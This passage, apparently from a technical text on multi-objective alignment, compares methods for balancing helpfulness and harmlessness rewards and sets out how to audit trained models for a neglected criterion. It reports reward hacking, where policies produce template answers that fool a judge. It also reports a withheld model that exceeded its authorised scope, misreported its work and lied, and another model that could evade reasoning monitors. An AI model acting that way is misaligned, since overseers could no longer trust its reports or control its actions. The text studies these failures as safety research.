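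A toy problem from Agnihotri and colleagues separates these causes. A policy picks a number y between 0 and 1, and a pair of formulas scores it. DPO on comparisons labelled by a weighted sum missed large parts of the front, while a constrained method came close to the front. With the first of two pairs, √y − y and −y² (plus terms that don't depend on y), exact weighted sums would reach every point of the front, so any gap must come from the training or from using too few weights. With the second pair, (x + y)² and −log(1 + y), where x is a given input, a weighted sum always picks y = 0 or y = 1. But choosing each value half the time gives a better average on both scores than always choosing y = 0.5.

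The objection does hold when a team selects individual answers from a fixed dataset. Gu and colleagues built a subset of HH-RLHF whose best answers form a partly concave front, and when they selected training data by weighted sum, they got no answers from the concave part.

Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, can select such answers. It multiplies each score's shortfall from the best available score by a weight, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall. E falls short of the best scores, 6 and 1.0, by 2.6 and 0.25. With weights of 1 and 10, its largest weighted shortfall is 2.6, compared with 3 for B and C, so the rule selects E. When applied to average rewards instead, the rule selects a mixture of two thirds B and one third C, with a largest weighted shortfall of 2.33.

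### Training one model per trade-off

The most direct method is to choose several sets of weights, train a separate model on each weighted sum of the rewards from the same starting point, and discard the dominated models. Each additional trade-off requires another full training run.

Evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, raising the harmlessness weight from 5.2 to 7.0 lifted average harmlessness from 0.70 to 0.80, but raising it from 21.6 to 42 lifted average harmlessness only from 0.95 to 0.99. SURF corrects for this by training at a first set of weights, measuring the distances between neighbouring results, and using these distances to estimate how far along the front each weight lies. It then chooses new weights that should give equal distances, and repeats. The distances depend on the units of the rewards, so the team should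 put the rewards on a common scale first.

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) does the same job without reinforcement learning. At the exact optimum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r₁ and putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for pairs labelled on the first criterion:

−log σ([β · φ − w₂ · (r₂(preferred) − r₂(rejected))] / w₁),

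where φ is how much training has widened the log-probability gap in favour of the preferred answer. The second reward enters as a margin, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe it. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the more helpful answer scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. At the start of training φ is 0, the bracket divided by w₁ is 2, and the pair gets a weight of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 in the update. If the more helpful answer scored 2 points higher on harmlessness, the pair's weight would be 0.88. MODPO still needs a separate run for each set of weights, and a reward model for the second criterion.

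### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one run per reward:

1. Train one specialist on each reward, all from the same starting model.
2. Average their parameters, λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, with coefficients that add up to 1.
3. Score the answers from several such averages on held-out prompts, and keep the preferred one.

With two rewards, two fine-tuning runs give a continuous range of models, and trying a new trade-off takes no further training. The method assumes that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the specialists' scores. This is plausible only if fine-tuning has left the specialists close to their shared starting point. Rame and colleagues proved this assumption approximately for a simplified case and found that it held across their tasks.

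LLaMA-7B was trained to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Soups gave a front of trade-offs about as good as the one from separate weighted-sum runs. On a measure where lower is better, soups did worse than the separate runs on news (0.367 against 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

Soups, which average the weights of specialist models, do worse when the specialists are further apart. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one Mistral-7B model only for helpfulness, which scored 9.5 on helpfulness and −11.8 on harmlessness, and another only for harmlessness, which scored −7.2 and 13.1. The midpoint of those scores is about 1.2 and 0.6, so an averaged model would have to be much better than the midpoint just to match the starting model's 2.3 and 1.8. Training on a weighted sum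 of the rewards dominated the soups along the whole front.

### One model that takes the trade-off as input

A policy can also receive the desired trade-off with each prompt. In Rewards in Context (RiC), which Mukherjee and colleagues summarise, developers score every training answer, write the scores after the prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the answer. When they use the model, they write the scores they want in the same place.

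RiC then converts the weights into target scores. With J criteria, it sets the target to the maximum for every criterion whose weight is at least 1/J, and proportionally lower for the others. For two criteria with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the targets are the highest helpfulness score in the data and a harmlessness score 60% of the way from lowest to highest. With equal weights, both targets are the maximum, although possibly no training answer reached both. One model covers every trade-off, but its answers may not match the target scores.

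### Hypervolume

Hypervolume measures how good a whole set of results is. With two criteria, each result covers a rectangle that stretches from a fixed reference point to its own scores, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. For two results (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), measured from the reference point, it is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂).

On the range-scaled scores, B covers an area of 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 and C covers 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35. Together they cover 0.475. Adding E, which lies near both, raises this by only 0.005, so maximising hypervolume favours results that are both good and different from each other.

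Changing a reward's units doesn't change which set has the larger hypervolume, but moving the reference point can. Measured from a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 0.2, B alone covers 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and C alone covers 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Moving the helpfulness reference to −4 reverses the order, with B covering 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 and C covering 7 × 0.7 = 4.9. Since a reward model's zero is arbitrary, a published hypervolume means little without its reference point.

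Mukherjee and colleagues train several policies together to maximise hypervolume. The policies share one network and differ only in the final layer, so five take little more memory than one. The exact hypervolume formula has a term for every subset of policies (31 for five, over a million for 20), though random sampling can approximate it. The method scores each policy by the likelihood it gives to answers in a fixed dataset, weighted by their rewards, so it never scores new answers during training. It produced better fronts than RiC, but the experiments did not include soups, MODPO or weighted-sum reinforcement learning because RiC had beaten them in earlier work.

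Hypervolume can also serve as the reward. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write circuit designs one after another, and rewards each design for the hypervolume it adds to the set already found. After ten rounds, this beat training on a single combined score by 14.4 percentage points of hypervolume. The approach suits circuits because users want many different designs from one model, whereas a chat model needs to behave consistently.

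### Updates that improve every criterion

At each step of a single run, gradient methods seek a change in the parameters that raises every reward at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes each reward's gradient gᵢ and finds the shortest weighted average, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. If its length is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change improves every reward. Otherwise, a small step in the direction of the average raises every reward. A Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal, although all Pareto-optimal points are stationary.

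Suppose a model has just two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (10, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). They conflict, since their product is −6. The smallest average puts a weight of

α = (g₂·g₂ − g₁·g₂) / (g₁·g₁ + g₂·g₂ − 2 g₁·g₂) = (1 + 6) / (100 + 1 + 12) = 0.062

on helpfulness and 0.938 on harmlessness, which gives the direction (0.06, 0.75). The table shows how fast each reward rises along this direction and several others, for an update of length 1.

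| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | 9.96 | −0.53 |
| MGDA | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GAPO, gradients divided by their length | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| GAPO, gradients divided by their squared length | 7.53 | 0.08 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.4 | 8.82 | −0.15 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.7 | 6.66 | 0.20 |

The plain sum follows the larger gradient and lowers harmlessness. MGDA raises both rewards by the same amount, but it follows the smaller gradient almost entirely and gives up most of the possible gain in helpfulness. A gradient may be small because its reward is saturated, in which case MGDA concentrates on the criterion that needs the least improvement. It may also be small because of the reward's units. Dividing a reward by ten shrinks its gradient tenfold, which increases its influence on the update direction in MGDA but reduces it in a weighted sum.

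Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, rescales the gradients before averaging them. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of units. With two rewards, the calculation then becomes trivial, because the shortest weighted average of two gradients of equal length always weights them equally. Dividing by the squared length instead favours the larger gradient, and in the example helpfulness rises 100 times as fast as harmlessness.

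A version called P-GAPO sums the normalised gradients with the team's own weights, so it no longer guarantees that every reward rises. In the example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make harmlessness fall. Two unit-length gradients can cancel only if their weights are equal, so with exact gradients and unequal weights, the update never settles at a compromise. The intermediate results in the experiments probably depend on noise and on when training stopped.

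He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid computing a separate gradient for each reward. Their method, PAMA, combines each answer's advantages instead. The combined advantage is the smallest one if all are positive, and zero if they differ in sign. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, so training reinforces only answers that are better than expected on every reward. It takes about as much computation as ordinary single-reward training.

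This rule can discard useful information. In the running example, no answer is above average on both criteria, with or without E, so applying the rule to each answer teaches the policy nothing. Yet moving equal amounts of probability from A and D to B would improve both averages. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof treats the policy as a single probability rather than a distribution over several answers. Using the smallest advantage also brings back the scale problem of the minimum.

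*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, a method that starts from the team's stated weights and uses DPO losses instead of reward models. RACO computes the weighted gradient g₀, then looks for the direction that most helps the worst-off criterion within a distance of c times g₀'s length from g₀. A larger c allows a larger correction. In the example with equal weights, c = 0.4 reduces the damage to harmlessness, and c = 0.7 improves harmlessness.

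The correction can go too far and favour a criterion to which the team gave little weight. RACO therefore caps each criterion's share in the correction at its stated weight. It provably converges to a point that is also stationary for the stated weighted sum, so the weights still have a meaning at the end of training.

### Experimental comparisons

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*.

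| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Safe RLHF hardly changed harmlessness, probably because the starting model almost met its limit and the multiplier fell quickly. A floor is supposed to work this way, so the comparison reflects where the limit was set more than how good the method is. P-GAPO beat weighted sums with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

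PAMA beat weighted sums and a version of MGDA that needs less computation on models of 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Every test paired a reward for longer answers with one other reward, such as humour or harmlessness. These pairs are rather easy to combine, and PAMA also drops negative advantages, which could have helped by itself.

Chen and colleagues tested a harder conflict. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, and in 60% of the pairs the better summary was also the longer one. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on brevity, only RACO improved on both criteria, and it had the best Pareto front for each model. The joint gain must have come mainly from the other 40% of pairs, because when the two criteria favor opposite summaries, one margin can rise only if the other falls.

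On safety data, with GPT-5.1 as judge, RACO won 51% to 79% of comparisons for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, it won only 46% to 49%, except when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts. The standard error would then be about 5.5 points, so many of these results are close to a tie.

Gu and colleagues made the widest comparison of costs, using Llama 2 7B with harmlessness and helpfulness rewards. Their own method, ParetoHqD, fine-tunes the model on about 100 undominated answers per trade-off, then on some of the model's own best answers. They classed answers as "collapsed" if they were repetitive or shorter than five words.

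| Method | Trade-offs | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum reinforcement learning | 5 | 2,273 | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 924 | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| MODPO | 5 | 514 | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| RiC | 11 | 132 | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 | 0.753 | 7.0% |

They blame the collapse on weighted sums that teach conflicting patterns. That can't explain the collapse in the soups, because each of their specialists trained on only one reward. In another test, selecting the small training set by weighted sum gave a collapse rate of 6.7%, against 6.1% for their own selection rule, so the small, high-scoring dataset seems to matter much more than the rule. More than a third of answers from the weighted-sum reinforcement learning runs collapsed, so those runs were probably not well tuned, and their five trade-offs can't cover as much of the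 front as eleven. The GPU hours are more informative. Each weighted-sum run took about 455, so soups need less compute in total from the third trade-off onwards.

### Fronts drawn with the training rewards

Most of these fronts show scores from the same reward models used to train the policies. Li and colleagues present this as a source of consistency, but it also lets a policy move the front outwards by exploiting an error in a reward model. A method that optimises harder can therefore look better on the plot even if its policies are worse in practice.

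A second set of evaluators can reveal differences that the training reward models miss. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare answers, it clearly preferred the version of GAPO that divides by length to the one that divides by squared length, although the training reward models had rated them similarly. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports ratings from a language-model judge alongside the reward scores, and checks whether each model follows the weights it was given. Before discarding any model, a team should redraw the front with evaluators not used in training, since a model that looks dominated on the training rewards may not be dominated under other evaluators.

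### Choosing a point

A front rules out dominated models but doesn't rank the rest. If five finished models had average scores equal to those of answers A to E, three reasonable selection rules would lead to three different choices.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Most helpful model with harmlessness of at least 0.72 | E |
| Knee point | C |
| Nash bargaining from (1, 0.2) | B |

A floor is the easiest rule to explain and audit. But the result can depend heavily on where the floor is set. A floor of 0.70 selects B, and one of 0.76 selects C. If each harmlessness average has a standard error of 0.03, the 0.05 difference between B and E could be due to chance.

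A knee point is where the front bends most sharply, so that moving either way makes one criterion much worse and the other only slightly better. It is commonly defined as the point furthest from the straight line between the two ends of the front. Finding it requires no stated preferences, but this is also a weakness, because the shape of the front doesn't show how much harm or help matters. The choice also depends on the end points, so removing D moves the knee from C to B.

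Nash bargaining treats each criterion as a party to a negotiation. It maximises the product of the gains over a fallback, the result if the parties fail to agree. For a single model, that product is the hypervolume measured from the fallback. The zero points and units of the rewards don't affect the choice, which is convenient for reward models. But the team has to justify the fallback, because lowering its helpfulness from 1 to 0 changes the choice from B to C. The method makes most sense when the criteria stand for different groups of users, since giving helpfulness and harmlessness equal bargaining power is a value judgement.

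The remaining option is to show people the models' answers without identifying the models, and ask which model they would rather deploy. This is the only one of the four options that doesn't depend on the reward scores, and it can reveal faults that no reward measures. It is also the slowest, since five models make ten pairs and 200 prompts per pair would take 2,000 judgements. Rare harms may still not appear in any of them.

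A team could also serve B to 60% of users and C to the rest. This would score higher than E on average on both criteria, but users would be treated differently for no reason they could see. Training another model between B and C is usually better. If all the models lie on one straight trade-off line, as Plaut's agents did even after joint training, the line has no knee, and the team has to choose based entirely on how much it values each criterion.

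## Checking the trained model for a neglected criterion

However a team combines its rewards, it still has to check whether the trained model has got worse at something that matters. The team can't tell from the covariance shares and other training logs, because they contain only the scores that training was raising. An audit needs the starting model, the trained model, and prompts and evaluators that were not used in training.

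### Fixing the tolerated losses

Before training starts, the team writes down the largest drop it will accept on each criterion, and the evaluator and prompts it will use to measure that drop. If the team sets these limits after seeing the results, it can easily justify whatever drop occurred, especially when the overall score has improved.

A loss on a criterion is easier to judge from the failure rate than from the success rate. For example, if harmless answers fall from 95% to 93%, harmful answers rise from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. No finite test can confirm that a model meets a tolerance of zero.

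### Why a rising total is poor evidence

The total reward can rise because the model improves on every criterion, because one criterion gains more than another loses, or because the model finds answers that a reward model overrates. Reporting each reward separately shows whether one rose while another fell, but detecting overrated answers requires an outside evaluator.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of overrating. A model can give three answers, with starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Only the third answer has that feature, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Reward and quality have a high correlation of 0.82 over the starting model's answers, even though the third answer has the highest reward and the lowest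 quality. The exact optimum changes as follows when the KL penalty, β, gets weaker.

| β | Probability of the third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because training also moves probability from the second answer to the first. It then collapses as the rare, overrated answer gains most of the probability, while the reward keeps rising.

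Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they optimised harder and harder against a learned reward model while tracking a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The gold score rose, peaked and then declined while the training reward kept rising. The gap followed regular curves whose form depended on the optimisation method. Dai and colleagues note in their work on over-optimisation that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. They add that most later studies also use a gold model because human evaluation is so expensive. Such studies therefore measure disagreement between two models as a substitute for disagreement with people.

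*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also affects DPO, which has no separate reward model. Performance degrades in a similar way once the policy has moved far from its reference. The survey also describes reward models that reason before scoring. These beat simpler ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train policies. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers an explanation: training results depend on the reward's accuracy among the best responses, whereas validation data mostly contain ordinary ones.

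Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so a team can't assume the early part of a run is safe.

### Two recent runs that peaked and fell

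In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 20 training steps, the same judge and a stronger one from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so it was affordable only for these periodic checks.

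| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,000 | 368 |
| Stronger judge's highest score | 31.2%, near step 240 | 67.5%, near step 200 |
| Stronger judge's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

On the medical test questions, the training judge's score rose to 72% while the stronger judge's score fell. In science, the stronger judge's score dropped by more than 21 points between its peak and step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

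The stronger judge's scores may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the other rose. They accept that this doesn't rule out errors that change as the answers change, but the templates in the answers make a real decline the more likely explanation.

The same divergence appeared without a judge in Verma's search agent, whose training score rose while its exact matches with reference answers fell.

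Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out some criteria at random at each step. Dropping about half raised the late average from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, though it barely changed the peak in medicine. Another method, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ most, scored 27.0% in medicine, lower than with no intervention. Each condition had only one run, but this result is a reason for caution about methods that shift weight toward rewards with more variation.

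### Scoring every criterion before and after

The team runs both models on the same held-out prompts with the same settings, then reports the result for each criterion on its own line, next to the loss the team will tolerate. It uses exact checks first, wherever they exist. For the other criteria, a judge from a different model family can score all the answers, and people can score a random sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

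Some criteria concern how the model reached an answer. Verma notes that two search agents can have the same accuracy even though one reads its sources and the other answers from memory, and only the first is likely to cope with unfamiliar questions.

The human labels can also test whether each reward model still ranks answers as people do. If agreement weakens while the average reward rises, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises treating this as an incident, even if no score has crossed its limit. The labels should cover the trained model's own answers, particularly the highest-scoring ones, and not just old answers. The reward models that Dai and colleagues tested were much less accurate on unfamiliar answers, and the share of such answers grew as training went on.

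### How many prompts it takes

Suppose helpful answers rise from 70% to 76% and harmless answers fall from 95% to 93%. With equal weights, the total rises from 1.65 to 1.69. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in harmlessness with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200.

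With 500 prompts per model, the chance of detecting it is only about 27%, so a team that finds "no significant change" has learned very little.

The formula assumes that the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same prompts, the team can instead use a paired test, which counts the prompts where the outcome changed. If responses change from harmless to harmful on 4% of prompts and from harmful to harmless on 2%, the paired test needs about 1,200 prompts.

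Breaking results down by prompt type can help even more. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are risky and all the harmful answers come from them. The share of harmless answers to risky prompts would then have fallen from 75% to 65%, and about 330 risky prompts per model would be enough to detect the drop. The breakdown also shows where to look for the cause.

Testing more combinations of criterion and prompt type produces more false alarms. With five criteria and ten types of prompt, there are 50 tests, and at the 5% level an unchanged model would fail two or three of them on average. The team can choose a few critical combinations in advance and recheck failures in the others on new prompts. Dividing the 5% level among all 50 tests makes false alarms rarer, but each test then needs more than twice as many prompts to detect the same change.

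A model should pass the audit only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the criterion's score lies entirely below the tolerated drop. If the tolerance is 2 points and the true harmlessness rate has stayed at 95%, a model has an 80% chance of passing with about 1,900 prompts for each model.

### Removing rewards and moving weights

Held-out scores show which criterion fell but not what its reward was doing. To find out, the team retrains from the same starting model with one reward removed, then with its weight moved up and down. In the running example, suppose the starting policy gives each answer a probability of 25%, β is 1, and the weights are 1 for helpfulness and 4.4 for harmlessness. The exact optima are:

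| Run | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Both rewards | 4.07 | 0.64 |
| Harmlessness reward removed | 5.62 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness reward removed | 2.15 | 0.91 |
| Harmlessness weight 20% higher | 3.74 | 0.71 |
| Harmlessness weight 20% lower | 4.43 | 0.56 |

Average harmlessness fell during training, but without the harmlessness reward it would have fallen much further, to 0.29. The reward works, but the other rewards outweigh it. Raising its weight by 20% restores harmlessness to its starting level but lowers helpfulness by 0.33 points, and the team can decide whether to accept that trade-off.

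If removing a reward changes nothing, the reward may be saturated or may vary only between prompts. It may also have a near-duplicate that still rewards the same behavior, so similar rewards should be removed together as well as individually. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping the same fraction of criteria independently.

Five rewards would need five removal runs and ten weight changes, so it makes sense to start with the criterion whose loss exceeded the tolerated amount. The team should also repeat the main run with a new random seed to see how much the scores vary by chance. Short runs save money but can miss late failures. In both of Yang and colleagues' main runs, a test that stopped at step 200 would have shown only improvement.

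Verma states how strong the evidence is for each conclusion from such tests. The runs testing four changes to the structure of the search agent's reward went far enough to support a conclusion. Verma also planned three runs that each removed a single auxiliary reward, but one ran out of memory, one paused at about step 250 and one had not started. Verma's link between wasteful searching and a missing cost penalty is therefore still partly a guess.

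### What the audit can miss

The evaluators may share the reward models' biases, such as a preference for long, confident answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out a neglected criterion. One safeguard is to test the evaluators as Fein and colleagues tested reward models, by padding correct answers or adding a hedge. People can also grade some answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Developers can't set a tolerance for a criterion they haven't thought of. A language check would have caught the translation model that stopped writing Japanese, but only if someone had thought to run it. Simple statistics such as length, language, repetition and refusal rate can reveal faults of this kind, and so can reading randomly chosen answers. However, a fault that appears in none of 300 random answers could still have a true rate as high as 1%.

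Repeated use of the same tests makes the results look better than they are. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 93% harmless and the team tests each on 500 prompts. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 95%, enough to hide the fall in the example above. Verma's best agent peaked at 66.7% on a test of about 36 trivia questions but scored 55.6% on 500. The team can avoid this problem by setting aside one set of prompts and using it only once, for the final decision.

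### A model held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as a likely major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work accurately to users.

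The decision worked like a veto, since greater ability did not make up for the failures on one kind of test. The new model might well have had the higher average over all the tests. The case doesn't show that one training reward had dominated another. The original news report did not name the two evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or why.

Separate reporting also matters for models that a company releases. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra found it less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instructed it to.

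Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. A developer that sets the tolerance, runs the tests and profits from the release has a conflict of interest. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside evaluators make it harder to overlook an awkward result, but using them doesn't settle who should decide whether to release a model.

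### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while held-out scores fall on most criteria | Over-optimisation of faulty rewards | Return to the best held-out checkpoint and repair the rewards before training further |
| One criterion's reward rises while its held-out score falls | An error in that reward model | Label the new high-scoring answers and retrain the reward model |
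| A criterion and its reward both fall, and removing the reward makes things worse | Other rewards outweigh it | Raise its weight or set a floor |
| Removing a reward changes nothing | Saturation, a near-duplicate, or no variation within prompts | Check the logs, then merge or redesign the reward |
| An easy criterion improves at a harder one's cost, and moderate weight changes hardly matter | The easy reward pays out whether or not the model earns the hard one | Make the easy reward conditional on the hard one |
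| The loss is confined to one type of prompt | Too few such prompts in training, or a floor on the overall average | Add prompts of that type and give them their own floor |
| Harmful answers and useful answers to harmless requests both become rarer | Safety training that rewards refusal in general | Add harmless requests that look harmful |
| A criterion falls after a later stage, but repeated sampling still finds good answers | Changed habits, with the ability intact | Replay earlier examples or distil from the earlier checkpoint |
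| Answers turn into templates or grow to the length limit | A shortcut that satisfies the judge | Penalise the shortcut directly, or vary the criteria between steps |
| Evaluators disagree about whether a criterion improved | A bias in at least one evaluator | Have people grade the disputed answers blind |
| The model passes the usual tests but fails the sealed one | Repeated selection on the usual tests | Replace those tests and use more prompts |
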